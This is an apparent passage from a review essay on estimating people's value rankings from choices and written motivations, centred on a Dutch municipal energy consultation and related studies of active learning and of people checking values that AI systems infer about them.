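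The combined rule produces the vaguest advice. Cost and landscape share first place, and adjacent values among the other three don't differ significantly, so the council would learn little about whether to lead, step back or bring people together. This may describe the municipality fairly, but it could also hide a split. If half the residents ranked leadership first and self-determination last, and the other half did the reverse, both values would end up in the middle. The two most popular options are about this question, so the council should check the distribution of individual rankings before concluding that nobody feels strongly.

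The averages also depend on how ties are counted. Tied values all take the highest position in the tie, so a resident who mentions only leadership counts under method M as ranking the other four values second, and a five-way tie under method C counts as five first places.

The human judges' answers don't show which of these rankings the council should believe. Methods M and combined differ by only three comparisons in the test, but one ranks leadership first and the other ranks it among the last three.

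The order was different again in the 2022 paper. Both MC and the combined rule ranked cost-effectiveness first, followed by landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. A council would have concluded that residents care least about deciding for themselves, whereas self-determination is third in the later paper. The extra 1 for cooperation in the 2022 matrix may explain why cooperation did better there, but it isn't obvious why it would also move leadership above self-determination. Whatever the cause, a change in the calculation reversed what a council would have learned about municipal and private initiative.

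#### How far the rules adapt to a person

The averages do not show how much individual rankings change. TB and MO leave most people's rankings close to those from method C, while MC and the combined rule move values by many more positions. The combined rule reduces the number of 1s in a participant's matrix from 21 to an average of 15.71, which removes about a quarter of the presumed links between values and options. It removes many more links for some people than for others (standard deviation 3.74).

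Liscio and colleagues take the large changes and the good match with the judges as a sign that the estimates are tailored to individuals. Most of the evidence for this comes from the match, since shuffling everyone's values at random would also produce large changes.

All three rules in the sequence need a written motivation, so they change nothing for the 500 participants who only divided their points, more than a third of the survey. These participants keep all 21 ones and the ranking from method C. Any support for the combined rule from the judges' answers doesn't apply to them, and a council that adds their rankings to the others would be mixing two methods with very different scores.

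### How much the match with the judges is worth

The main weakness of the test is that the judges read the same motivations that the better rules use. If a resident wrote only about the municipality taking charge, most readers would say the resident ranks leadership above landscape, and any rule that counts mentions would give the same ranking. If the resident actually cared most about the landscape but didn't write it down, the judges and the rule would make the same mistake, and the test would count their agreement as a success.

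The test isn't circular, though. The judges read the texts and not the value labels, so a label that made no sense to a reader would have reduced the rules' agreement with the judges. The judges also saw the points and could have given them more weight. When the methods disagreed, the judges usually sided with the motivations. This is evidence of how informed people interpret such material, but it doesn't show that they interpret it correctly.

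A test could avoid this overlap without contacting anyone. A researcher could hide one of a participant's motivations, estimate the ranking from the points and the remaining motivations, and check whether that ranking predicts the values mentioned in the hidden one. Participants who wrote motivations wrote 3.7 on average, which would be enough for this test. The test would only show whether a ranking predicts what people write, but it would check the ranking against the participant's own words, and it might show whether the points improve the prediction.

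Showing judges only the pairs on which the methods disagreed was sensible, because pairs on which they all agree don't help distinguish the methods. But the combined rule's 71.3% and the ratio of 2.64 therefore apply only to those contested pairs, not to a person's whole ranking. Suppose the methods agree on half of all pairs and match the judges on 70% of those. Over all pairs, method C would then match the judges about 49% of the time and the combined rule about 71%, a ratio of about 1.5.

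Keeping only the comparisons on which the judges agreed creates a similar problem. Liscio and colleagues did this to reduce the effect of individual biases, and the judges used the answers differently, which suggests that they had such biases. But it leaves out 147 of the 269 shared comparisons, probably the harder ones. M, MC, TB and the combined rule score higher on the agreed comparisons than with either judge separately, while the scores of C and MO lie between the two judges' figures. Less noise would explain some of this, since removing noise raises a method's score only if the method was picking up something real. But I expect two readers to agree most often when a resident names a value outright, and those cases are also the easiest for a rule based on mentions.

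The combined rule agreed with each judge more often (63% and 51%) than the judges agreed with each other (45%), although these figures cover different sets of comparisons. This doesn't show that the rule judges residents better than a person does. Each judge departs from the literal text in their own way, so a rule that follows the text can agree with each of them more often than they agree with each other.

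Two evaluators are also very few, especially since readers often disagree even about which values a text expresses. Liscio and colleagues suggest using a more diverse group or asking evaluators to predict how someone else would respond, which they call "vicarious" answers. Either would probably improve the test, but a larger group can still share a wrong assumption about a resident. Liscio and colleagues say that consulting the participants would be the most effective approach, and Liscio argues in his dissertation that automatic methods alone may misjudge people's value preferences because these are largely implicit. Participants in the energy survey never saw the rankings estimated for them, so nobody knows how many would have accepted them.

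The result is still useful for the Delft group's purpose, which is to show people an estimated ranking of their values as feedback during a consultation. The group hopes that people will find a ranking meaningful if it resembles human intuition. When a resident has explained their choices, a ranking based on those explanations is much closer to an informed reader's ranking than one based on points and the common matrix, so it is the better first guess to show the resident, who can then say where it is wrong.

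## Simulations of asking participants to correct labels

The most direct way to correct a value label is to ask the person who wrote the text. In the energy survey this would have meant asking 876 people about 3,229 motivations, and many probably wouldn't have replied. Liscio and colleagues therefore propose asking a few participants at a time, starting with those whose answers should improve the estimates most.

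They adapt *active learning*, in which people label only the examples that a selection rule picks, round by round, as the most useful. A common rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the texts whose labels the model is least sure about. Liscio and colleagues wanted a rule that serves the rankings as well as the labels. Theirs picks the participants with the largest choice-motivation conflict, on the assumption that the biggest conflicts may reveal the biggest mistakes. Each round has five steps:

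1. A language model learns from the motivations that already have confirmed value labels, then predicts labels for all the others.
2. For every participant it hasn't asked yet, the software estimates one ranking from the points (method C) and one from the predicted labels (method M).
3. It measures the gap between the two rankings.
4. It asks the participants with the largest gaps whether their labels are right, and they correct any that are wrong.
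5. Their motivations join the training material, and the next round begins.

Some participants will answer that the labels are right. The conflict then doesn't come from the labels, and Liscio and colleagues would invite them to reflect and to change their points or write more.

### Measuring the gap

The gap in step 3 is the *Kemeny distance*, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

$$d_K=\sum_{j<k}\left|c_{jk}-m_{jk}\right|$$

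The sum covers each pair of values $j$ and $k$ once. The term $c_{jk}$ is 1 if value $j$ ranks above value $k$ by points, −1 if it ranks below, and 0 if they tie. The term $m_{jk}$ is defined the same way for the motivations. A pair therefore adds 0 if its order is the same in both rankings, 1 if it is tied in only one of them, and 2 if its order is reversed. Five values form ten pairs, so the largest possible distance is 20.

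The same formula can measure how far a correction moves a ranking. In the earlier example, a participant had chosen large-scale generation because it was cheap, but an annotator had labelled the motivation "nature and landscape". These are the rankings that the pseudocode for MC gives before and after the correction:

| Pair | Original label | Corrected label | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness, landscape | Landscape first | Tied | 1 |
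| Cost-effectiveness, leadership | Leadership first | Cost-effectiveness first | 2 |
| Cost-effectiveness, cooperation | Tied | Cost-effectiveness first | 1 |
| The other seven pairs | Same order | Same order | 0 |

The distance is 4, or 5 if TB then breaks the tie for first place. (These distances and those in the examples below are calculated from the published formula and rules. They are not results from the paper.)

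The software chooses whom to ask before the label is corrected, so it can only compare the points with the motivations. For this participant, the gap between them is 12 with the wrong label and 8 with the right one. The mistake widened the gap, as Liscio and colleagues assume, but two thirds of the gap would exist without it.

### What the simulation found

Liscio and colleagues tested the loop with simulated participants. They hid the annotators' labels for each participant's text and revealed them when the rule picked that participant. The simulated participants therefore always replied and agreed with the annotators. A real resident might disagree with the annotators, which is the main reason for asking.

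The model was RobBERT, a Dutch language model with 125 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Trained on nine tenths of the labelled data, it reached an F1 score of 0.64 on the remaining tenth. If it added labels as often as it missed them, about 36% of the labels it assigned would be ones the annotators had not assigned, and it would miss about 36% of theirs. Two English models scored only slightly higher, at 0.65, on a machine translation of the texts, so Liscio and colleagues kept the Dutch originals.

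The loop ran ten times, each time with a different tenth of the data set aside for testing. The model started with the labels of 10% of the other participants, and the rule then added 39 participants, or 5% of those available, in each of five rounds. This implies a pool of about 790 people, so the loop left out the 500 who had written nothing. One baseline picked 39 participants at random in each round, and another used uncertainty sampling to pick 145 motivations, regardless of who had written them.

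All three rules raised the F1 score quickly and came close to the ceiling of 0.64 once the model had about 30% of the motivations. The rankings improved similarly. With about 15% of the motivations, uncertainty sampling produced slightly worse rankings than the other two rules, although the F1 scores were almost identical. Liscio and colleagues take this as some support for picking people instead of texts, but they consider the differences too small for a definite conclusion. Picking people by conflict was not clearly better than picking them at random.

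The 30% figure may be the most useful result for a council. That is roughly 870 motivations, which would take about 35 hours to label at the pace Kaptein reported, compared with about 130 hours for the whole set.

Even when the model had learned from every label, though, the rankings based on its predicted labels were fairly inaccurate. They were on average 1.88 away from those based on the annotators' labels, or slightly less than one reversed pair per person. The standard deviation was 2.88, so many rankings were probably almost right and some badly wrong. The average distance may also understate the model's error, because the model seems to have predicted labels for the same texts it had learned from. Rankings for new participants would probably be worse.

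### Why conflict was a poor guide

Liscio and colleagues suggest two reasons for the null result. The rankings depend mostly on how many labels are right, and in such a small dataset every rule improved the labels about equally fast. Conflict may also have been too common to be informative. Even with the annotators' own labels, the average gap between a participant's two rankings was 8.0 (standard deviation 3.5).

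A gap of 8.0 is very large, given that a strict ranking is on average 10 away from an unrelated one. Each pair of values adds 1 to the distance if the unrelated ranking has a tie, and otherwise 0 or 2 with equal chance. Many choice rankings contain ties, which lowers that average. The rankings from points and from motivations may therefore be hardly more alike than unrelated rankings would be. Part of the cause is probably the common value-option matrix, which allows only five strict orderings, whatever people choose. Asking about labels can't remove this part of the gap, because the loop keeps using the same matrix.

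Ties make the gap even harder to interpret. Suppose a participant's motivations name none of the five listed values. Method M then ties all five, and each of the ten pairs adds 1 to the distance from a strict choice ranking. The total is 10 (again calculated here, not reported in the paper), which is above the average of 8.0 although the participant hasn't contradicted anything. A participant whose motivations put all five values in a strict order would have to reverse half of the pairs to reach the same distance. The rule therefore selects participants who don't mention the values as well as those whose motivations conflict with their choices.

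Silence of this kind was common in the survey. The annotators attached 2,098 labels for the five values to 3,229 motivations, so at least 1,131 motivations (35%) have none. Some of the participants who wrote these named only a value that Liscio and colleagues had dropped, such as a fair distribution of benefits, so the software would treat them as silent.

The simulation fits this explanation. In every round, the conflict rule picked participants who had written fewer motivations than average, which Liscio and colleagues attribute to ties. The texts of silent participants still have some use, because a model must also learn when to assign no label, but each person the rule picks contributes less text.

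One remedy would be to count only reversed pairs. The silent participant would then score 0, and the participant with the wrong landscape label would score 4. Testing this would take fairly little work, because the code that Liscio and colleagues deposited includes all three selection rules.

Even when a conflict is real, its size doesn't indicate how much a participant's answer would change the estimated ranking. Suppose a resident gives all 100 points to the municipality taking the lead and writes one motivation, which the model labels "leadership". The points leave all five values tied, so the gap is only 4 and the rule will rarely pick this person. But the label alone determines their ranking, and if they meant cooperation, the correct ranking is 8 away from the estimated one. For the participant with the wrong landscape label, the gap was 12, but correcting the label moved the final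 ranking by only 5.

The simulation couldn't have shown this kind of benefit. It scored only the rankings of participants set aside for testing, whom the rule could never pick, so it measured how much some people's answers improve the estimates for others, but not for the people who answer. It also compared the rankings with those from the fully trained model instead of those based on the annotators' labels, so a rule that avoided one of that model's mistakes would have scored worse.

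Liscio and colleagues warn that picking the largest conflicts could also fill the training material with outliers, whose answers may be unrepresentative or careless. Random selection largely avoids this and would give the council a fair estimate of how often the labels are wrong, at least among people who reply. It did about as well in the simulation, so it seems the better default until another rule outperforms it.

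### Choosing who labels a text

Another approach is to choose the annotator as well as the text. Ordinary active learning is based on the assumption that someone can supply the right label for any text the software picks. But readers often disagree about values, so the label depends on who supplies it. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, 2024) describes software that first selects a text and then selects one annotator to label it. Two of the researchers also worked on the Delft energy studies.

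They compared random selection of annotators with three rules meant to give minority views more weight. One picks the annotator who has most often used the label that is rarest so far. Another picks the annotator whose earlier texts least resemble the new one, and the third picks the annotator who is least like the others available. This was a simulation with stored labels too. The table gives the share of labels that each approach saved, compared with using all of them:

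| Task | Labels per text | Choosing annotators | Ordinary active learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a chatbot's reply safe? | 73 | 30–38% | 0.1% |
| Does a tweet express care? | 4 | 0.4–5.6% | 0.2–12.7% |
| Does a comment dehumanise people? | 3 | 3–62.5% | 25–60% |

Choosing which annotators to ask reliably reduced the number of labels needed only when each text had dozens of annotators. Even then, picking annotators at random saved 36.8% of labels, so most of the saving seems to come from collecting one label at a time instead of all 73. Non-random rules affected which views the model learned. Picking the annotator least like the others improved predictions for the people the model served worst, but made the model less accurate about the group as a whole.

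If the purpose of a consultation is to learn what the writer meant, the writer is the only suitable annotator, so there is no choice of annotators to make. The method could still help with residents who don't reply. Outsiders have to label those residents' motivations, and a varied set of annotators would at least show how much interpretations differ.

Van der Meer and colleagues also found that, on the tweets, uncertainty sampling at first made predictions of individual annotators' labels worse, because it kept collecting labels for texts on which people disagreed. The same could happen in an energy consultation. A model's predictions for a vague motivation may stay uncertain however many similar ones it was trained on, because the text doesn't contain the answer.

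*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that researchers should separate such plausible differences from annotation errors. It proposes taking them into account when choosing texts, annotators and the form of the label. The form of the label would matter with real participants, because two residents might write the same sentence and confirm different values. A model that has to give one answer would treat one of them as mistaken. A label such as "60% leadership, 40% cooperation" would keep both answers, but the Delft ranking rules would also have to change, because they accept only a yes or a no for each value.

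### Choosing what to ask

Liscio and colleagues mention other rules that they did not test, such as picking participants with the most unusual division of points or the most ties in their rankings. They also suggest asking participants whether the software has put two values in the right order. This would suit people with many ties better than asking them to check their labels, because a silent participant has few labels to check.

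Active learning adapts questions about pairs to each person's earlier answers, but this doesn't always help. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people choosing between two cases. Each case represented an option in a moral dilemma but was only a list of 3 to 15 unnamed numerical features. Each simulated person scored the cases, usually with a fixed weight for each feature. The software chose 5 to 50 questions, either at random or by active learning, and then predicted the person's answers to 1,000 new comparisons.

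Active learning did better as long as people answered consistently and the software assumed the right kind of scoring. Keswani and colleagues then broke these assumptions one at a time:

- **Changing preferences.** With five features, the better of two active-learning methods usually recovered after a person changed their weights. With ten features and a late change, both methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes worse.
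- **The wrong model.** When people used simple if-then rules, or features that the software couldn't see, the advantage shrank or disappeared.
- **Noise.** If people had stable weights but sometimes answered carelessly, the better method kept its lead. If the weights themselves varied from question to question, active learning had almost no advantage.

These problems are realistic. In a study by some of the same researchers, real participants decided which of two patients should get a kidney and answered some comparisons repeatedly over ten sessions. For certain comparisons, 10–18% of answers differed from the person's usual choice.

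The result for the wrong model is the most relevant to the energy survey. The conflict rule relies on rankings from a matrix that is probably wrong for many residents, and it too did about as well as random selection. The comparison is loose, because Keswani and colleagues chose questions for one person, while the Delft loop chooses people to train a shared model. But in both cases, a selection rule can find informative questions only if the model of the person is roughly right. Changing preferences could also matter. If Liscio is right that people construct their value preferences while deciding, the first questions might change what the later ones measure.

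More recently, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, trained a model on 3,956 people's answers to the World Values Survey, a large international questionnaire. For a new respondent, the software keeps a range of possible value profiles and asks the question whose answer should help most in predicting their answers to a set of target questions. It then narrows the range and repeats. It stops when the expected information from the best remaining question is only a small fraction of that from the first.

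Xu and colleagues replayed the stored answers of 848 other British and American respondents. The software stopped after an average of about 8 of the 131 questions, and by then it had achieved 93.5% of the improvement in prediction that all the answers would have given. A standard adaptive test, which places people on a single scale, achieved at most 42.2%.

The improvement is small, however. The difference between those two percentages was 1.65 percentage points of accuracy. If both are shares of the same total, the full questionnaire improved predictions by only about three points. On a second survey, of Americans' opinions and beliefs about the world, the software achieved 62.5% of the improvement with about 8 of 33 questions, and the standard test achieved 58.3% with almost ten. The difference between these two results was not significant.

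Xu and colleagues predict survey answers rather than rank values, and their method has to be trained on thousands of completed questionnaires. A municipality asking about its own energy policy has far less data, but it could apply the same principle by asking participants about the labels whose correction would probably change a ranking most.

Suppose the model gives a 40% chance that the resident with one motivation meant cooperation, not leadership. The correction would move their ranking by 8, so the expected change is 0.4 × 8, or 3.2. If there is also a 40% chance that the landscape label in the other example should be cost-effectiveness, the expected change is 0.4 × 5, or 2. The software would ask the resident with a gap of 4 before the participant with a gap of 12, the reverse of the order under the Delft rule. This method only works if the model is wrong about as often as its probabilities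 imply, which the municipality could check on the stored annotations before contacting anyone.

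## Studies in which people check the values inferred about them

Participants in the Delft simulation could only confirm what the annotators had already decided, but a real resident has more ways to object. Suppose a resident gave 20 points to large-scale generation, an annotator labelled the motivation "nature and landscape", and the software then showed the resident the resulting value ranking.

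The resident may say that the label is wrong because they wanted one large site for its price. *Correcting a label* changes the evidence, so the software can recalculate the ranking. Or the resident may accept the label but say that leadership matters more to them than the landscape. *Correcting a ranking* changes the conclusion but not the evidence, so the same points and labels would produce the same mistake in the next consultation. The resident may also accept both the label and the ranking but decide, after seeing them, to move the 20 points to another option. *Changing a choice* doesn't imply that the estimate was wrong, because the old points may have reflected what the resident wanted at the time.

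Counting all three as corrections would exaggerate how often a model is wrong. Few studies test whether a correction helps, which requires making a new estimate and checking whether it predicts the person's further choices better than the old one.

### Values from a month of conversation

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat for several weeks with Day, a chatbot that behaved like a curious friend. The chatbot's instructions didn't mention values. The participants, who were 23 years old on average, came from the researchers' personal and professional networks. They sent about 159 messages each, on subjects from gaming to burnout.

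Participants also filled in a version of Schwartz's questionnaire with 57 questions, three for each of 19 values, answered on a six-point scale. A language model then answered the same questions on each person's behalf, based on their chats. Its answer matched the participant's exactly 30.1% of the time and was within one point 63.6% of the time. The rank correlation between the two sets of value scores was about 0.58.

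If the two sets of answers were unrelated and spread evenly over the scale, about 17% would match exactly and 44% would fall within one point. Real answers aren't spread evenly, so a model can come close by guessing what a typical young person would say. Weighted kappa corrects for this, and it penalises large misses more than small ones. For some values it gives a very different picture:

| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
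|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Wealth | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| Security of society | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Public image | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Freedom of thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

For freedom of thought, the model was within one point three quarters of the time, yet its answers were almost useless for telling who cared about it more. For humility it matched fewer answers but did much better at telling people apart. (The percentages for single values fit 63 answers each, which would be 21 people, not 20. The difference is too small to matter.)

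#### Which chart people chose

In a two-hour interview, participants compared two charts of their values without knowing which came from the questionnaire and which from the model. Fifteen of the 20 said the questionnaire chart represented them better, and five preferred the model's.

The five had some good reasons for rejecting their own answers. One had misread several questions. Another said Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale, and that she would answer more boldly, as the model had, if she took the questionnaire again. A third liked the model's answers to questions where he had felt his own answer depended on the situation. Participants' questionnaire answers can therefore be wrong, and some of the model's apparent mistakes may have been the participants' own. The comparison also doesn't show how good either chart was, because participants had to pick one.

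#### What people rejected

Participants could read the model's reasons for each of its 57 answers, and they objected to several kinds of reasoning:

- **Reading silence as indifference.** One man rated the security of his country 5 out of 6. The model gave it 2 because he had never brought it up.
- **Relying on trivia.** The model decided that a participant cared little about wealth, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab.
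- **Confusing two values.** A participant described herself as embarrassed to exist. The model gave the avoidance of public shame a 6, but she gave it a 3, saying that she didn't really care what others thought of her.
- **Overstating a value.** Another participant enjoyed provoking reactions from the chatbot. The model concluded that power over people mattered to him (5), but he called it curiosity and gave power a 2.

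A consultation would have to handle each of these objections differently. In the kebab and embarrassment cases, somebody has to change or remove the label. The man who enjoyed provoking the chatbot agreed that the explanation sounded like him and objected mainly to the strength of the conclusion, so he needs a way to correct the score. When the chats don't bear on a value, the model needs to be able to answer that they contain no evidence either way, an option it didn't have.

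People sometimes dropped their objections. After reading the model's explanation, the man who had rated national security 5 agreed that he never thought about it. Yun and colleagues regard this as automation bias, in which people give up their own view because an explanation is fluent. So even when people confirm an inferred value, their confirmation may not be reliable.

The participants' objections did not improve the profiles. Yun and colleagues had generated all the material before the interviews, and they report no new estimate based on what participants said.

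#### Answers to new questions

They did test the uncorrected profiles on new questions. A model answered five questions as if it were the participant, two about wealth and community and three that participants had written themselves, such as what love means. Each participant rated four unlabelled answers to each question, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". On a scale from 0 to 100, the average ratings were:

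| Basis of the answer | Rating |
|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 77 |
| The participant's questionnaire | 73 |
| Random values | 51 |
| The opposite of the participant's views | 35 |

Answers based on random values scored halfway up the scale, probably because pleasant, general text suits almost anyone. Answers based on the chats scored 26 points higher than that, but only four points higher than answers based on the questionnaire. Those four points may come from style, because participants rated how much an answer sounded like them as well as whether they agreed with it, and only the chats contained their way of writing.

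At the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI systems can understand human values, and seven agreed that such systems can have them. The 13 were agreeing with a claim about AI in general, not judging the profile they had just read. At least eight of them had preferred their questionnaire chart, since 15 of the 20 participants had. All participants went through the same stages with their own profiles, so the study can't show whether a plausible but wrong profile would have convinced as many.

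### Reviewing a profile with its evidence

*Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and Marshall, 2026) gave participants more opportunity to dispute a model's conclusions about them. It studied communication style rather than values, but its review step resembles what a consultation would need. A model read 90 days of meeting transcripts and messages from 20 employees of one organisation. It scored each employee on 92 statements, such as "I like to talk a lot", and attached excerpts as evidence. The employees scored themselves on the same statements, then reviewed the results alongside the excerpts.

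| Outcome of the review | Number |
|---|---|
| The participant accepted the model's score as matching their own | 141 |
| The participant rejected the model's score and kept their own | 142 |
| The participant settled on something in between | 42 |
| The participant adopted the model's score | 31 |
| No clear decision | 55 |

The researchers classified the reviews by what participants said aloud and call the counts approximate. Of the 215 disagreements with a clear outcome, participants kept their own score in about two thirds and moved towards the model's score in the rest. Some had forgotten a tense meeting or underestimated how much they talked. If the Delft software had shown residents their rankings, a resident's objection might have started such an exchange instead of settling the question.

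The model gave low scores when it found no examples of a behaviour, and these scores were often right. For example, it found no evidence that certain people snapped at colleagues, and they agreed that they didn't. In the chatbot study, the same inference failed for national security, probably because people can easily leave that concern out of chats about work and dinner, whereas an angry outburst would have shown up in three months of meetings. Values can also easily go unmentioned in the short motivations in an energy survey.

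Shang and colleagues also had a model write replies for ten workplace situations. Participants ranked the reply based on their inferred profile first 42.5% of the time, a generic reply first 32.5% of the time, and a reply based on their own scores first 25% of the time. Shang and colleagues say that a test would ideally follow one or more rounds of review, but they used the profile from before the review because they didn't yet know whether the method was feasible. The replies based on the profile could also draw on excerpts from the person's conversations, so their higher ranking doesn't show that the model's scores were better than people's own.

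A simpler check is to ask people whether a single inferred answer is right. In *GRAVITY* (2025), GPT-4o used ten examples from each person to predict whether they would agree with five further statements. The 120 participants, 30 each from the United States, Brazil, Japan and India, confirmed an average of 84% of the predictions. Because the statements were new, this is a stronger test than asking people to approve a summary of what they had already said. But participants were shown the predictions, and some may have accepted one that was merely reasonable. Collecting their own answers first and comparing them afterwards would have been safer. The 84% also describes the predictions before any correction, so it doesn't measure what correcting them would add.

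### Endorsing a value

People can also endorse a value without saying it explains anything they did. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes a process that gathers values from a group and records them on *values cards*. This produces a *moral graph*, a collection of judgements that one card is wiser than another in a particular context. For a village planning its energy supply, the graph might record that "leave the landscape intact for the next generation" is wiser than "keep this year's bills low".

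A resident who chose large-scale generation because it was cheap could sincerely agree that landscape ought to count. "Landscape" would still be the wrong label for their motivation, but it might be a better guide to what the municipality should do than the correct label, because the resident would stand by it. The organisers of a consultation therefore have to decide whether to ask "Is this why you chose the option?" or "Is this what ought to count?". If they mix the two, people who answer the second question will appear to correct labels that accurately described their motives.

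The moral graph describes a group's judgements about which values are wiser. It does not estimate how one person ranks those values, so that person's choices are not a suitable test of it.

### Answering the model's guesses

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, did put people's answers back into the estimate and test it on new cases. In their first study, 21 people watched a simulated farm worker pick apples near other workers and judged whether it behaved respectfully. The procedure went as follows:

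1. The software grouped the available scenarios by similarity and showed one typical scenario from each group. The participant said whether the behaviour was respectful and why.
2. A language model guessed which features the participant was using, such as whether the worker stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others they might consider.
3. The participant said which of these mattered to them and which didn't. If this changed their view, they could go back and revise their comments.
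4. The software picked the scenario about which the model was least certain and asked the participant to judge and explain that one too.
5. The model then used the whole conversation to judge new scenarios.

Participants afterwards judged 50 scenarios themselves so that Blair and colleagues could compare the model with those judgments. A second study, with nine people, used the same procedure for dilemmas in which a self-driving car must choose whom to put at risk.

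The main comparison is with a version that collected comments but left out the guesses and replies. The dialogue raised accuracy by 9 percentage points in the first study and 12 in the second, although the second figure is very uncertain (95% interval 4 to 27). This is direct evidence that asking people to respond to guesses about their reasons can improve predictions of their later judgements.

Whether the improvement comes from correcting mistakes is less clear. The dialogue also gave the model more text about each person, which may explain some of the benefit. Participants also made the test judgements after the dialogue. If a suggested feature persuaded someone to define respect differently, their later judgements would follow the new definition, and only the model with the full dialogue would have a record of it. Seven of the 21 participants in the first study and one of the nine in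 the second revised their comments. For them, the procedure may have both corrected an estimate and changed a choice. But most participants didn't revise their comments, and Blair and colleagues say that the dialogue helped even when people's opinions were fixed.

The time spent on the dialogue could instead have been used to collect more choices. Blair and colleagues trained a small neural network for each person on 30 of that person's judgements, without explanations. The table compares the results. The time for 30 judgements is calculated from the average time participants took to make all 50.

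| | Respectful behaviour | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Accuracy with comments only | 59% | 53% |
| Accuracy with 30 judgements | 59% | 79% |
| Average time for the dialogue | 16 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Time for 30 judgements | 8 minutes | 7 minutes |

(For respectful behaviour, accuracy is the average of the accuracies for respectful and disrespectful scenarios, because one answer was more common than the other.)

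For respect, the dialogue predicted people's judgements better than 30 bare judgements did. For the self-driving car, the bare judgements predicted much better and took less than half the time. Participants may have been faster at them because they had practised in the dialogue, and the dialogue used GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Still, a council shouldn't assume that asking about reasons is the best use of a resident's time. Asking seems most useful when people mean different things by the same word. Participants used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair used exactly the same set.

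### Asking which feature mattered

Robotics researchers had tried a shorter question several years earlier. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) wanted to learn how people would like a self-driving car to drive. The usual method is to show someone two manoeuvres and ask which they prefer. Basu and colleagues also asked which feature, such as speed or distance from other cars, was most responsible for the preference.

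To use the answer, the software needs a model of how people pick a feature. Let $\theta_f$ be the weight that a person gives to feature $f$, and $\Delta_f$ the size of the difference between the two manoeuvres in that feature. The probability that the person names $f$ is

$$P(f)=\frac{e^{\beta\theta_f\Delta_f}}{\sum_i e^{\beta\theta_i\Delta_i}}$$

where a higher $\beta$ means more reliable answers. After each answer, the software gives more credence to the sets of weights that made the answer likely. (The formula fits features that people want more of. A strongly disliked feature has a large negative weight, which would make it the least likely answer.)

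In this model, the feature a resident names isn't necessarily the one with the greatest weight. Suppose a resident gives cost a weight of 2 and landscape a weight of 1, and two energy plans differ by 1 unit in cost and 3 in landscape. Landscape then contributes 3 to the difference and cost contributes 2, so with $\beta=1$ the resident names landscape with a probability of about 73%. The Delft rules don't take this into account.

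#### How much the extra question helped

Ten students each answered 20 ordinary questions and 20 that included the extra question about features. The software made a separate estimate from each set and used each estimate to choose manoeuvres in ten new traffic situations. The students preferred the manoeuvre chosen using the extra question 74% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

This is a good test because the people whose preferences the software had estimated judged its behaviour in new situations. But the 74% reflects both the content of the extra answers and the choice of comparisons. Software that asks about features picks different comparisons, usually ones in which the manoeuvres differ in only a few respects, and people in a pilot study answered such comparisons more consistently. The method also collected up to two answers per question, so part of its advantage could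 come from having more data.

Participants could skip the question about features when they were unsure. Basu and colleagues had found in simulations that allowing this improved the estimates, presumably because it kept guesses out of the data. A person checking a value label also needs an "I don't know" option, or the software will record an uncertain resident as having confirmed the label.

#### Later versions of the question

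In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare two mushrooms as a whole and feature by feature, and to describe which features mattered. The researchers assumed that any feature a person left out was irrelevant to the comparison. For instance, if someone mentioned only colour, the software added an artificial example in which the mushrooms swapped weights and the preference stayed the same.

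The Delft rule MC relies on a similar assumption. Peng and colleagues apply it only to the comparison in question, because a feature that is irrelevant to one choice can be decisive in the next.

Thirty-six people took part, 12 for each type of question. Estimates from the fullest answers were the most accurate, especially when few features mattered. Peng and colleagues present the gain as learning curves, not as a single number. They measured accuracy against a scoring rule they had given participants, who used it to work out which mushroom was tastier. The study therefore shows that people can report the features in a rule they have just learned, but not that they can report which of their own values drove a choice, which is harder to check.

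The extra questions didn't always take much more effort. People who compared every feature took longer than those who only compared mushrooms, but people who also described the important features didn't take significantly longer than the mushroom-only group. It's odd that adding a task would save time, and with 12 people in each group, the result may be due to who happened to be in each one. A municipality would have to measure the burden on its own residents.

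In two robotics papers from 2026, the robot also explains what it doesn't know. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot names the feature it is unsure about, such as how close it may come to a person, before people demonstrate a better movement. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, it does this before asking people to choose between movements. The researchers told participants in the second study what the robot should achieve, including keeping a mug upright and staying away from a laptop. When goals are fixed like this, an explanation can direct people's attention without changing what they are supposed to want.

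Telling a resident "We can't tell whether you chose this for the price or the landscape" might remind them of the landscape and lead them to choose it as their reason. It also leaves out any third reason. The question should therefore include the other values, "something else" and "I don't know" as possible answers.

An energy consultation could test fairly easily whether such a question helps. After residents had divided their points, the software would ask a random half of them which value best explained why they gave one option more than another. The other half would spend the same time dividing points among some extra options. The municipality would then re-estimate every resident's ranking and use it to predict how they divide points among a new set of options. The question would be worth asking if the predictions were better for the first half, whereas better predictions for the second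 half would favour giving people more choices.

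## Whether people can say which values drove their choices

Asking residents which value drove a choice helps only if they know the answer, they are willing to give it even when the screen already suggests a different one, and the question doesn't change what they are reporting. Most of the evidence on these conditions comes from choices much simpler than a municipal energy plan, such as which stockings are best or which home to rent.

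### The case against asking

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often can't say what influenced their judgements. When asked for a reason, they may name whatever cause seems plausible, as an onlooker would, rather than consult any memory of how they decided. They are sometimes right, but only because the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

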